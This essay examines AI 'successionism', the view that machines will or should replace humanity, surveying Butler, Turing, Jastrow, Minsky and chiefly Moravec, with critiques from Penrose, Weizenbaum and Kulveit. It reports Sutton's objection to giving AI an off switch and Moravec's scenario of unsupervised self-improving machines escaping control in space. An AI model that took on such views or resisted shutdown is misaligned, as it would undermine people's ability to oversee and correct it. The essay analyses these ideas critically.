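# AI pioneers who welcomed machine successors: Moravec, de Garis, Schmidhuber, Page and the reinforcement-learning school

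## What does it mean to welcome AI as humanity's successor, and how old is the idea?

Some prominent people in artificial intelligence have argued that machines will one day take humanity's leading place in the world, and that this is acceptable or even good. AI systems far more capable than any person would then do the science, run the economy and decide what happens next. People might live on in a lesser role, turn themselves into machines, or die out. The idea's defenders include some of the field's most accomplished researchers, and they have given reasons for it, though most people would probably find it repugnant at first.

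Five men come up repeatedly. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who spent most of his career at Carnegie Mellon University, called intelligent robots humanity's "mind children" and expected them to take its place. Hugo de Garis, a retired Australian researcher who tried to evolve artificial brains in hardware, wanted people to build godlike machines even though he feared a war over them. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, expects AI to spread through the galaxy and approves. Larry Page, who co-founded Google, reportedly accused Elon Musk of speciesism, which means giving a being's interests less weight only because of its species. Page is not an AI researcher, and his views have reached the public mostly through other people. Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, compares AI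 systems to children and says no parent would want to fit a child with an off switch, according to a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*.

### The word "successionism"

Succession is the passing of the leading role in civilization from humans to AI systems, whether or not humans survive it. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who opposes the idea, proposed the name "successionism" for the approving view in 2024, for want of a better term. He used it narrowly, for the view of people who expect machines to cause human extinction within present lifetimes and accept it. He thought their motives ranged from misanthropy to a feeling that AI systems are humanity's children. Based on informal conversations with hundreds of colleagues, not a survey, he guessed that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, would be content to see this happen.

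The word is now used more loosely and tends to cover anyone who finds a succession acceptable or desirable, including people who expect humans to survive it. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit applies it to ideologies that present the replacement of humanity as desirable, heroic or inevitable, and he quotes both Moravec and Sutton as examples. Kulveit believes such ideologies are false and dangerous, but most of his essay concerns why they spread. He argues that people who build AI have heard that it might kill everyone and want to think well of themselves, so they are drawn to stories in which building it is noble. One reader commented that it is bad form to psychologize opponents before answering their arguments. The objection has some force, and Kulveit's explanation also fits the older figures rather badly, because hardly anyone in the field was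 worried about extinction when Moravec began writing about machine heirs in the 1970s.

Not everyone on the approving side accepts the label. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 on the "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that humans would want it to take their place. The organizer, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, asked his audience to think of humanity as a torch that carries the flame of consciousness, and consider whether something else might carry it further. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Some guests called themselves transhumanists, who want to improve the human species through technology and keep some version of it going. Others were posthumanists, who want descendants that leave humanity behind.

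It is uncertain how common the view is. The Journal essay called it a niche position with influential believers, while Vox said it is not fringe. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told the Journal that few people hold it but that those who do are "in stations of great influence", which may reconcile the two accounts. All of these judgements are based on what people say at conferences and dinners.

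### Predicting it, approving of it, helping it along

A person can predict that AI will succeed humanity, think that this would be good, or hold that people ought to bring it about. Writers on both sides often fail to distinguish these views.

Someone can predict that machines will surpass us without approving of it. In 2024 Critch put humanity's chance of surviving the development of AI at about 15%, and he has spent years trying to improve it. Accepting that outcome as fine also requires a claim about value, such as that more intelligent beings matter more, or that consciousness is equally precious whatever it runs on. Someone could also think that a wise and happy machine civilization would be a splendid heir but doubt that anybody will ever build one.

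Many people who approve of succession also say it is inevitable, which makes it awkward to move from approval to a duty to help. If succession will happen whatever anyone does, a duty to help must rest on something people can still affect, such as how soon the machines arrive or what they are like. Faggella's phrase "a *worthy* successor" is about what they are like. Speed matters more to Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible, even at humanity's expense. Kulveit quotes another argument, from an essay by Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, that the only real choice is whether to hasten the revolution or wait for others to start it. This makes inevitability a reason to go first, but only for someone who already expects to gain by going first or to like the result.

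Kulveit also complains in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that, in his experience, defenders of succession argue for the modest claim that some handover in some future might be desirable, then proceed as if they had shown that the handovers likely to happen by default are good. The term "succession" covers both a willing bequest after a thousand years of reflection and a seizure of power next year.

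### What becomes of the people

The word "succession" leaves open what happens to human beings, and three outcomes turn up in the literature.

One possibility is extinction. At the New York gathering, a researcher from a major AI company told the Vox reporter that it would be all right if no humans survived, because the machines had been trained on human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them. Another is a protected retirement, in which machines run the world and look after people, much as people look after pets or elderly relatives. The remaining possibility is merger, in which humans eventually become the successors themselves. They do this by replacing parts of their bodies and brains, or by uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer so that the person is supposed to continue there.

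These outcomes can be mixed. A biologist at the same gathering looked forward to merging with AI but remarked that only a select group would make it through the transformation, which leaves open what would happen to everyone else. Whether merger differs from extinction can also depend on one's view of personal identity. If an uploaded copy of a mind is not the same person as the original, uploading everyone would mean human extinction. Retirement would last only as long as the machines needed people or cared about them. We therefore learn little from hearing that a writer "welcomed the machines" unless we know which outcome he had in mind.

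### Reinforcement learning and its school

Sutton's standing comes from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards instead of by copying examples. At each step the system, or agent, observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. It has to find actions that maximize the total of future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less, as in the sum *r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …, where *γ* is a fraction a little below one. A reward may arrive long after the action that earned it. A checkers player, for example, learns only at the end of the game whether it has won. The system therefore usually keeps an estimate of the future reward from each position, and corrects that estimate whenever the next position turns out better or worse than expected. Arthur Samuel of IBM built an early checkers program along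 these lines. The astronomer Robert Jastrow writes in *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's* that two computers improved by playing each other, learned faster once Samuel made them look further ahead when they were losing, and produced a player that beat Samuel himself. Sutton and Andrew Barto, his doctoral adviser, developed ideas of this kind into a general theory, wrote the standard textbook and shared the Turing Award for this work. The people who learned from them can be called a school because they share a view of the mind as well as a method. In this view, intelligence belongs to an agent that pursues goals and learns from its own experience. Nobody supplies model answers, so the agent isn't limited to human levels of skill. Someone used to thinking this way might understandably come to regard an AI system as a being with a life of its own, although the mathematics doesn't settle who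 should run the world.

### Machine heirs before and alongside Moravec

The idea that machines might inherit the earth is some eighty years older than the electronic computer. In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" and written by Samuel Butler, the future author of the satirical novel *Erewhon*. Butler treated machinery as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever as animals descend from simpler animals. He argued that usefulness to man shapes the development of machines as natural selection shapes that of living things. Watches, he wrote, had developed from the larger clocks of the thirteenth century and might yet drive clocks to extinction. He then asked which creature would follow man as master of the earth, and answered that "we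 are ourselves creating our own successors".

The letter anticipates much of the later debate. Butler's machines would surpass people morally as well as in power, since they would be free of jealousy, avarice and guilt. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on nineteenth-century ideas of mechanical evolution, likewise identifies this freedom from feeling as what raises them above us. Human beings would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and would probably live better for it. Butler argued for this protected retirement on the grounds that people treat their animals kindly because they depend on them. Machines would be kind for the same reason, since they would depend on people to feed them, repair them and above all reproduce them. He saw that this argument holds only until machines can reproduce by themselves, and he conceded that they might, since it is in people's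 interest to make machines that can.

At the end of the letter, Butler reverses himself and calls for "war to the death" against every machine, adding that if people find this impossible, their servitude has already begun. Read literally, the letter is a forecast and a warning, and its ending withdraws the welcome he gives machines in the middle. It is hard to know how literally to read it, because Butler also imagines a fertile union between two steam engines and solemnly identifies the knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe as a vestigial organ. In "Lucubratio Ebria", a later essay collected with the letter in *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), he instead treated machines as additional limbs of the human body, which is closer to merger than to rivalry.

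In a 1951 talk, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, considered what would follow if thinking machines were possible. They would not die, they could sharpen each other's wits, and they would soon outstrip human powers. He said we should therefore expect them at some stage "to take control", as they do in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*. In a BBC broadcast that year, he said people might keep the machines down by switching off the power at strategic moments, but he thought the species would still feel greatly humbled. He compared the prospect to being overtaken by the pig or the rat, and judged it remote, though likely to come within a thousand years if it came at all.

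This is a forecast, hedged with "if", and Turing called the prospect a danger that can give us anxiety. His readers disagree about whether he also relished it. Jack Copeland, who edited his papers, dismissed the vision as comic-strip material. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot reads it as gentle but partly serious mockery of people who panic about machines, and thinks Turing almost welcomed the lesson in humility. He certainly enjoyed teasing intellectuals, who he said would oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs and would then have plenty to do trying to understand them. But he could enjoy seeing pride punctured without wanting humanity replaced, and he didn't argue in either talk that machine control would be good.

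Two decades later, American magazines were covering a subject once treated as heresy. Darrach (1970), a journalist who toured the country's AI laboratories, quoted Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, as saying that man's limited mind "may not be able to control such immense mentalities". The remark reads like a warning, but Minsky's spoken remarks call for some caution. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, the science writer John Horgan recalls that before he met Minsky in 1993, a former associate advised him not to use any outrageous statement that Minsky would not repeat three times.

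Jastrow, who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, went much further in a 1978 essay for Time, published under his own name. By his figures, computer power had grown tenfold every eight years since 1946, or ten thousandfold in total, while the human brain had not grown in 100,000 years and the skull had room for only so much wiring. He therefore expected computers to begin matching the brain in the 1990s. John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, had predicted that a symbiosis would follow, with people supplying electricity and spare parts while computers managed a complicated society. Jastrow described this arrangement in his essay, then wrote, "The partnership will not last very long." He expected a new species to arise out of man, as man had arisen out of *Homo erectus*, and thought only a "carbon-chemistry chauvinist" would insist that it be made of flesh.

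Jastrow's timetable is muddled, since he expected computers to count as an emergent form of life in about fifteen years but allowed a million years for the new species, the pace suggested by the history of life. He was clearly at ease with the succession he forecast, and by using the word "chauvinist" he treated attachment to the human form as a prejudice. At the end he advised readers to be "neither surprised nor disappointed" if the first visitors from space resembled the robot Artoo Detoo. He did not urge anyone in the essay to hasten the succession.

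Jastrow's appeal to evolution drew a sharp reply in *The New York Review of Books* in April 1982, when a paleontologist reviewed his book *The Enchanted Loom*. The reviewer accepted that enough circuits, suitably connected, might equal human wit and insight, but he rejected the claim that the history of life points toward such machines. Most multicellular animals are insects, he argued, which have flourished without becoming more intelligent. For five-sixths of life's history there was little but bacteria and blue-green algae, which looked much the same at the end of that period as at the beginning. He described life as a bush with millions of branches and said Jastrow had treated the one twig that leads to us as the trunk. He also pointed out that computers do not breed, so even a real trend among animals would not be evidence about industry.

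This criticism seems to me-free ground on which both sides can agree: it leaves the engineering forecast standing and removes the comfort.

If machines surpass people, they will not be completing a plan that nature began. The reviewer preferred to call the change a true discontinuity in the earth's history. He also noted that Jastrow's book ends with a form of merger, in which a human empties his mind into a machine and lives on electronically.

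Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist who believed that the universe is fundamentally a process of computation, ranked AI among the three great events in history. In Getty Images' footage *Scientist, Edward Fredkin on historic significance of AI* (1982), he lists the creation of the universe, the appearance of life, and the appearance of artificial intelligence, which he considers as important as the other two. He is the hardest person in this early history to classify, because ranking AI this highly doesn't imply that he thought it was good or expected humans to lose their place. His tone is certainly not alarmed, and people sometimes read such remarks as welcoming a successor.

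By 1994 Minsky was writing about the subject at length and more optimistically. *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994) begins with medicine. Minsky argues that people will need to change their bodies and brains because their health often fails before they achieve the wisdom and wealth they want. They will start by replacing worn parts, then add devices that augment the brain, and finally replace the brain entirely using nanotechnology, or molecular-scale engineering. Scientific American, which published the essay, summed up the answer to its title as "Yes", and the essay's summary promises longer life, greater wisdom and abilities as yet unimagined. Minsky both predicts and welcomes a merger, in which people become the robots instead of being displaced by them. Readers who doubt that a person survives the replacement of their whole brain will find this prospect less appealing.

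Minsky's best-known line about machine successors, reproduced in Quotewise's *Will robots inherit the earth?*, is that the robots will inherit the earth, "but they will be our children". Jastrow's 1978 essay had already described the computer as a child of man's brain rather than his loins. Two years earlier, Moravec (1976) had opened *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* with the hope that thinking machines would extend the human mind as engines had extended human muscle. It was Moravec who took the idea of machines as our children literally enough to build an argument on it.

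## Why did Hans Moravec call intelligent robots our children?

Moravec argued that people hand down both genes and culture, so a machine that takes up our culture is our descendant even though it has none of our genes. He was already writing this way as a graduate student at Stanford, where he was trying to get a robot with a television camera to steer around obstacles. In an essay he wrote in 1976 and revised in 1978, he called intelligent machines the "progeny of our minds" and expected a descendant of human culture, but not of human genes, to inherit the universe. The idea reached a wider public through *Mind Children* (Harvard University Press, 1988), and he set it out most compactly in *The Universal Robot* (1991).

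### Two heredities

*The Universal Robot* argues that human beings have a biological heredity, carried by DNA, and a cultural heredity, which passes from mind to mind through example, language, books and, lately, machines. By Moravec's account, the cultural part already contains much more information, changes far faster, and has gradually taken on work that bodies and brains used to do. So far it still depends on people to read the books and repair the machines. But a fully intelligent robot could learn what people know, add to it and build better robots, so culture could continue without biology. Because these machines would have developed among us and learned from us, Moravec concluded that we can regard them as "the children of our minds".

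The claim about size is plausible. In *After Life* (1989), an article he adapted from the book, Moravec put human DNA at about a billion bits, which evolution had taken at least three billion years to find by trial and error. That is roughly 125 megabytes, less than a decent library holds. But size is a poor guide to importance, since DNA, unlike a library, builds a creature that can feel hunger and affection.

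Recent work supports the claim about speed. Nautilus reports that Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood of the University of Maine think culture has overtaken genes as the main force in human evolution, because practices now spread faster than genes. They study how living people adapt, though, so their work doesn't support the further claim that culture leaves people behind.

Moravec called that further step a genetic takeover, in which one carrier of heredity replaces another. He took the phrase from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who proposed that the first living things were clay crystals. As the website *The Origin of Life* explains, an organism in such a scenario contains more than one kind of heritable material, so a newer kind can take over from an older one. Moravec thought this was happening again, this time with DNA as the material being replaced, and he titled a 1989 book chapter *Human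 Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway*. In *Mind Children*, he wrote that our DNA "will find itself out of a job" once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves.

I think "children" and "takeover" fit together less easily than Moravec suggests, but only because a takeover would continue the line of descent and might not preserve anything else.

If Cairns-Smith was right, we descend from clay, but we don't resemble it or look after it, and most parents hope for more than descent from their children.

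In *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that our genes usually survive in our relatives after we die, while much of what we have painfully learned is lost. He thought of people as "uncomfortable halfbreeds", part biology and part culture, with bodies and instincts that no longer suit the world their minds have made. The poet and novelist Brad Leithauser (1989) titled his New Yorker review of the book *No Loyalty to DNA*, after a remark Moravec made about himself. A successor that inherited our knowledge without our genes would still preserve what Moravec thought worth keeping.

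### The retina calculation

For culture to live in machines, the machines must be able to do whatever brains do. Moravec had unusually definite views about how much computing this would take, and they came from frustration. In Charles Platt's *Superhumanism*, a 1995 Wired profile, Moravec recalls that by 1979, after ten years of work, his robot could reach its goal three times out of four but needed five hours to travel 90 feet. He had decided that his computers were about a million times too weak, and that this was a bigger problem than his programs.

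To put a number on the brain, he started with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood its circuits fairly well, and engineers had written programs that did a similar job for robots, so he could compare the two directly. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the fullest working. The retina divides the image into about a million small regions and checks each for edges or motion ten times a second. An efficient program needs about 100 computer instructions for each check. Multiplying these together,

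1,000,000 regions × 10 checks per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second.

Moravec then scaled up from the retina to the whole brain. In 1991 he multiplied by ten thousand and got ten trillion operations per second, the power of ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers. By 1998 he was multiplying by 100,000, the ratio of the brain's volume to the retina's, which gave 100 trillion. In *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 article, he compared weights instead. A 1,500-gram brain is about 75,000 times heavier than the retina's 0.02 grams of processing circuitry, which gave 75 trillion, and he rounded that up to 100 trillion. The tenfold increase since 1991 came entirely from the larger multiplier, because his figure for the retina stayed the same.

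This estimate assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per gram as the retina. Moravec himself called that step "a risky extrapolation" in the essay *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*. The 1998 paper gives the retina about 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a thousand times as many. If he had scaled by neurons instead of volume, he would have got one trillion instructions per second, a hundredth of his published figure. In *Matter Over Mind*, a review of *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books, the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose (1990) complained that too little was known about the different parts of the brain for such extrapolations to carry much weight.

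Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of about 3 trillion instructions per second, a thirtieth of that estimate. He found it plausible that Kasparov's brain could play chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would make the two evenly matched, as they nearly were. But he gave no independent reason for choosing a thirtieth, and a third would have sounded plausible too if Deep Blue had needed ten times the power.

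By Moravec's count, the computing power that a given sum could buy was doubling every year in the 1990s. At that pace, even a hundredfold error would move his forecast by less than seven years. A more serious problem is that having a powerful enough computer doesn't mean knowing how to program it. Moravec assumed that somebody would write efficient programs that do the same work as large groups of neurons, rather than copy the brain cell by cell, which would probably take more than 100 trillion instructions per second.

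Moravec's early forecasts were badly wrong. In the 1976 essay he thought a million dollars might buy human-equivalent hardware within ten years. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) postponed the hardware to the end of the century and expected "truly smart machines" by 2010. He admitted to Platt that he had been overoptimistic, and said he had then collected a hundred data points on the history of computers and done the calculation properly. After that his forecasts stayed fairly steady. In *Mind Children* he allowed about forty years, and in 1999 he still expected a robot with human intellectual abilities by 2040.

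Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. In 1998 he expected home computers to reach 100 trillion instructions per second before 2030, and a top gaming graphics card already performs roughly that many arithmetic operations per second. The comparison is loose, because a graphics card does huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, while Moravec was counting the instructions of a general-purpose machine.

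### Four generations of robots

Moravec expected engineers to repeat the course of animal evolution, starting with seeing and moving, because he didn't think a fast computer would become intelligent by itself. He pointed out that animals have been perfecting these skills for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old. We find reasoning impressive because we are bad at it. In 1991 he judged ordinary computers a million times better than people at arithmetic, about equal at chess and proving theorems, and a million times worse at perceiving and acting in the world. He therefore thought engineers would reach a full mind by building robots that could cope with a kitchen. *The Universal Robot* allows about a decade for each of four generations of robots, and Moravec added figures for their computing power in 1999.

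| Generation | Dates given in 1991 | What it adds | Comparable animal | Instructions per second (1999) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | Follows fixed programs for many physical jobs | Lizard | 5 billion |
| Second | 2010–2020 | Learns from success and failure | Mouse | 100 billion |
| Third | 2020–2030 | Rehearses in simulation | Monkey | 5 trillion |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | Reasons and generalizes | Human | 100 trillion |

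His running example is a robot making beef Stroganoff. A first-generation robot follows a list of steps. If it bangs its elbow on a cabinet while chopping the beef, it will keep doing so until the owner moves the robot or the manufacturer fixes the software.

A second-generation robot has several ways of doing each step, such as chopping with the right or left hand, and a number for each that sets how strongly it prefers that option. Separate programs detect trouble, such as the robot's elbow hitting a cabinet, and send a "pain" signal that lowers the numbers for whatever the robot has just been doing. A well-charged battery or a finished job triggers a "pleasure" signal, which raises them. After enough knocks, the robot switches hands without being told to. This is a simple form of reinforcement learning. An owner could also train the robot by saying "good" and "bad", if the manufacturer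 had connected those words to the two signals.

Leithauser noticed that *Mind Children* introduces "pain" and "pleasure" in quotation marks, then drops the marks and uses the words as if they meant the same for robots as for people. The complaint is fair, because the mechanism explains why the robot stops using its right hand without establishing whether it feels pain.

The third generation can practice in a simulation of itself and its surroundings. It runs through the recipe many times before starting and adjusts its preferences after each simulated collision as if it were real. Moravec expected the simulation to take a large community of researchers many years to build, because it would need all the everyday knowledge people don't notice they have, such as what a kitchen cupboard probably contains or how hard to turn a faucet. In the 1999 version, the simulation also models people. If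 asked why there are candles on the table, the robot might reply that its owner likes candlelit dinners and that it likes to please its owner.

The fourth generation adds a reasoning program. Such programs had always needed small amounts of tidy information. Camera images don't supply this, but the simulation would. Moravec thought the combination could replace humans in every essential task.

Events have not followed this order. Robot vacuum cleaners are common in late 2026, as Moravec predicted in 1999, but the all-purpose household robots he expected by 2010 are not. AI systems already do mathematics and write software at a level he did not expect until the 2030s. He was right that reasoning would be easier to automate than housework, but he also thought that common sense would have to come from robots moving about in the world, and today's systems learned much of it from text.

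### Would the children share our values?

In one respect, systems that learn from text fit the kinship argument better than Moravec's robots do, because they acquire a large part of human culture by reading it. But they could inherit what people know without inheriting what people care about, and the word "children" is comforting only if they inherit both.

Moravec wrote in 1991 that intelligent machines were already "sharing our goals, and being shaped by our values". Earlier in the essay, he says that robots will slowly develop purposes of their own. The two claims are compatible, since both are true of human children. But in his design, a robot's purposes depend on the programs that issue its pain and pleasure signals, and a manufacturer chooses those programs. Two robots could read the same books and learn the same recipes, yet one could find it rewarding to please its owner while the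 other found it rewarding to sell him things.

Under the theory of two heredities, human children inherit both genes and culture, but robots inherit only culture. Children's capacities for affection, shame and sympathy come largely from their genes, and these capacities are much of the reason upbringing works on them. Engineers may find a good substitute for robots, but they would have to build it, because cultural descent wouldn't provide it. Moravec partly conceded this in 1995. When Platt objected that a society relying on laws programmed into robots looked unstable, Moravec agreed and said that everything would depend on how people made the machines.

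Moravec had another reason to expect robots to resemble us. In his 1985 article *Robots That Rove*, he said he had come to think that intelligent robots would have to be more like animals and humans than he used to believe, because a machine that moves around in the world faces the same pressures as an animal. That may be true, but his favorite evidence for such pressures is the octopus, whose intelligence evolved separately from ours. His 1978 essay describes octopuses that work out how to open a container of food. Nobody supposes that octopuses share our values, even though they have solved some of the same problems as we have.

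The largest difficulty comes from evolution, on which the whole argument relies. In his 1970s essays, Moravec says that societies able to sustain the fastest expansion sooner or later dominate, and that self-improving machines will be subject to the same competition. Machines that spent resources on their aging human parents would then lose ground to those that didn't, unless something prevented it. Moravec wrote in 1978 that intelligent machines, "however benevolent", threaten our existence because they can live in our ecological niche, a few pages before calling them our progeny.

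Penrose was alarmed that Moravec could contemplate this so calmly. He wrote in The New York Review of Books that natural selection had operated among living things for billions of years, and that he could hardly imagine trusting a new version of it among computer programs. His distrust seems justified to the extent that Moravec offers no mechanism for preserving human values once people have stopped choosing which machines to build.

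### Is kinship a reason to be glad?

Even if the machines take after us, Moravec still has to explain why people should welcome being overtaken by them, and he gives several reasons.

Moravec's most personal argument was about death. He wrote in the 1970s that everyone dies anyway and that whatever immortality we can hope for lies in our children and our culture, so we should be happy to see that culture become as capable as possible. He also argued that holding it back would be suicidal. A country that stopped developing technology would fall to its military or economic rivals. If all of humanity stopped, an asteroid, a virus or some other disaster would eventually destroy it, whereas a larger and more capable civilization would have a chance of surviving. In 1995 he added that people have Stone Age brains and are miserable in cities of strangers, so we might build "new children who are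 properly suited for the new conditions".

The appeal to disasters supports having a civilization that can deflect asteroids, but machines don't obviously need to run it. If the machines survive and the people don't, "we" have survived only if the machines already count as us. The argument assumes the kinship claim, so it can't be used to support that claim.

The argument from death is stronger. Teachers take pride in pupils who surpass them, and adoptive parents love children who share none of their genes, so Moravec was surely right that descent doesn't require shared DNA. Someone who loves mathematics could be glad to think of it continuing after the last human mathematician. Still, most people who hope to live on through their work want human readers, and a parent's love for a child has little to do with how capable the child is. Moravec asked whether we shouldn't be happy to see our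 culture grow stronger. People who value culture as he did will readily say yes, but he gives others little reason to change their minds.

He was also inconsistent about whether it matters if anyone welcomes the robots. He told Platt that people like him were "mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder", because progress happens to people as evolution does. Yet *Mind Children* ends by saying that humans have acquired some foresight, which evolution lacks, and can choose their direction.

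### Weizenbaum, Penrose and Moravec's reply

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, was a fierce critic of Moravec. He had fled Nazi Germany as a Jewish boy in 1936 and later wrote ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist in conversation. According to Platt's second-hand account, Weizenbaum complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. He defended a similar comparison in a 1998 conversation with the media scholar Bernhard Pörksen, available in English as *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Pörksen reminded him that he had accused Moravec of aiming at a "final solution to the question of humanity", and asked what an AI professor's fantasies had in common with Nazi racism.

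Weizenbaum answered that Moravec of course didn't practice the Hitler salute in front of the mirror, but he saw in both Moravec and the Nazis a degraded picture of human beings and the fantasy of a perfect new man to be created at all costs. The Nazis had described Jews as vermin before murdering them. He argued that describing people as nothing more than information-processing machines likewise destroys respect for them and makes their disappearance seem bearable. He refused to discuss whether the robots were feasible, which he called a losing game. He thought this picture of people was already doing harm, even if the machines were many generations away.

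The comparison is unfair to Moravec, who didn't propose to kill anybody and didn't hold any group of people in contempt. Weizenbaum also offers no evidence that readers of *Mind Children* came to treat others worse. But he identified a real problem with the kinship argument. It treats the body as a temporary container for what matters, and someone who believes this will find it easier to accept the loss of human bodies.

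Weizenbaum also suspected that men who talk of fathering robots suffer from "uterine envy", a jealousy of women's ability to bear children. Platt had already asked Moravec, whom cancer treatment had left infertile, whether his love of robots was a displaced wish for children. Moravec said no, because the obsession began long before the illness. Such a motive wouldn't make his argument false anyway. Weizenbaum also told Pörksen that a machine can never be a human being, because each person is the product of an individual life in a particular society and a machine's history must be different. Moravec could have agreed, since children's histories also differ from their parents' and he never said that the robots would be human.

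Penrose's objections were cooler. Platt mentions that he twice used the word "horrific", but in the review both uses refer to Moravec's description of surgery for transferring a mind to a computer, not to robots as heirs. Penrose complains that Moravec never considers whether these heirs would be conscious, and he sets out three possibilities. The right computation may be enough to produce a mind, as Moravec assumes. A computer may be able to imitate everything a brain does and still feel nothing, as the philosopher John Searle held. Or the brain may do something that no computation can reproduce, as Penrose himself believed, in which case computers will never truly understand anything and people will stay in charge. Searle's case is the worst for Moravec, because the machines would outdo us and take over, and the planet would belong to "insentient robots".

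In 1999 Moravec gave a reasonable answer to Penrose's own view. If brains have some ingredient that computers lack, he wrote, we will eventually find particular skills that robots can't acquire even with enough computing power, and so far there is no sign of any. This doesn't answer Searle, whose unconscious robots would pass every test of skill. Moravec tended to treat that possibility as idle. If a robot claims to be conscious and seems conscious, he asked, how could anyone prove that it isn't? Perhaps nobody could prove it either way, but we would want to know before leaving everything to the robot.

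Moravec's best-known defense of the kinship idea was a reply to Platt, who had remarked that the machines would eventually bring about our demise. Moravec said he didn't consider it a demise. He said the robots would be a continuation of us, and would no more make us extinct than children make the previous generation extinct.

This is a fair reply about the adults. Every generation gives way to the next, and if the robots harmed nobody, the people alive at the time might lose no more than their grandparents did. But extinction also means that no further generations of humans follow. When children replace their parents, the species continues, but Moravec's robots could replace the children too. He stressed to Platt that the market would force nothing on anyone, because people would choose whether to buy a cleaning robot, then one that learns, then one that seems to care about them. But a person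 could happily buy all of these without agreeing that there should be no more people.

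## What did Moravec expect to happen to human beings?

Moravec expected people to enjoy a long, comfortable retirement and then lose the Earth. He described this future most fully to Platt in 1995 and gave it at least an even chance of happening. In his second book, *Robot* (Moravec, 1999), he expected machines to surpass human intelligence by 2050.

### Retirement at birth

Moravec said that by about 2040 there would be no job that people could do better than robots. Companies would automate from the bottom up, starting with the assembly line, then bookkeeping, product design and planning, and finally management. Goods would then be very cheap to make, but nobody would be earning wages to buy them. He proposed taxing the companies and paying everyone a pension for life.

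In Dike Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* (about 1993), Moravec described how everyone could come to live on a state pension. The American pension system was already running short of workers to support the retired, he said, so the government would have to top it up from general revenue, including taxes on companies. As automation pushed older workers out of their jobs, the government would lower the retirement age to cover them, eventually all the way to birth. Moravec admitted that this was redistribution and that it went against his "free-market reflexes", but he saw no point in giving people incentives to work harder when even the best of them were no match for the machines. Poor countries could benefit too, because a robot factory doesn't need skilled local workers. A country could live on taxes from such factories, much as Kuwait lives on oil.

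This plan deals with the missing customers, but it leaves people with very little power. Moravec credited unions with spreading the gains of the industrial revolution to workers, but thought their method was no longer effective. Unions succeeded partly because factory owners needed workers and lost money during strikes. A retired population couldn't strike, so its income would depend on its votes and on the companies continuing to obey the law.

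Moravec thought the change had already begun. He told Platt that unemployment in Europe had risen to around 15% and that the rise would essentially never reverse. Unemployment in the European Union had fallen to about 6% by 2025, so his prediction was at least far too early.

### The orphaned laboratory

Moravec wanted to build the law into the robot companies' programming, so that they would pay their taxes and behave. Platt pointed out that the companies would also be programmed to compete, and that competing firms look for loopholes. Moravec conceded that a company might go rogue. Law-abiding companies would then have to suppress it, economically or by force, and antitrust clauses would make dangerously large firms split up. Platt objected that this was a second set of rules to deal with breaches of the first, and that the system still looked unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed.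 He said that designing the machines and their laws would be "the most important thing humanity ever does", and that it would occupy the best minds of the twenty-first century.

Moravec expected the trouble to come from space. Robots don't need air, they can work in zero gravity, and engineers can easily shield them from radiation. In the asteroid belt they would find plenty of minerals and no rules about pollution or safety. Moravec had made the economic case in 1978, when he compared the forty billion dollars it cost to put people on the Moon with the one billion it cost to land machines on Mars. He imagined factories in the asteroids that build more factories. If each factory builds an average of *b* new ones a year, and a fraction *d* of all the factories wear out each year, their number after *t* years grows roughly as *e*^((*b* − *d*)*t*). This growth continues as long as *b* is larger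 than *d* and the raw materials last.

At first the parent companies on Earth would control all this, and people would control the companies. But a company might send its hazardous research to a laboratory in space and then go out of business, leaving nobody to supervise a laboratory that can repair, copy and improve itself. Moravec called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

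A bankruptcy is an odd thing for the fate of humanity to depend on, because somebody takes charge of a failed firm's assets today, and a government that could write laws into robots could presumably require a laboratory to shut down when its owner did. But Moravec's scenario requires only that one group of machines escape, at any time and for any reason. If the chance of an escape were 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for a century would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and for five centuries less than 1%. A safeguard that has to work forever must become much better with time or be able to recapture any machines that escape. Moravec proposed police for robot companies on Earth but nothing comparable for the asteroids.

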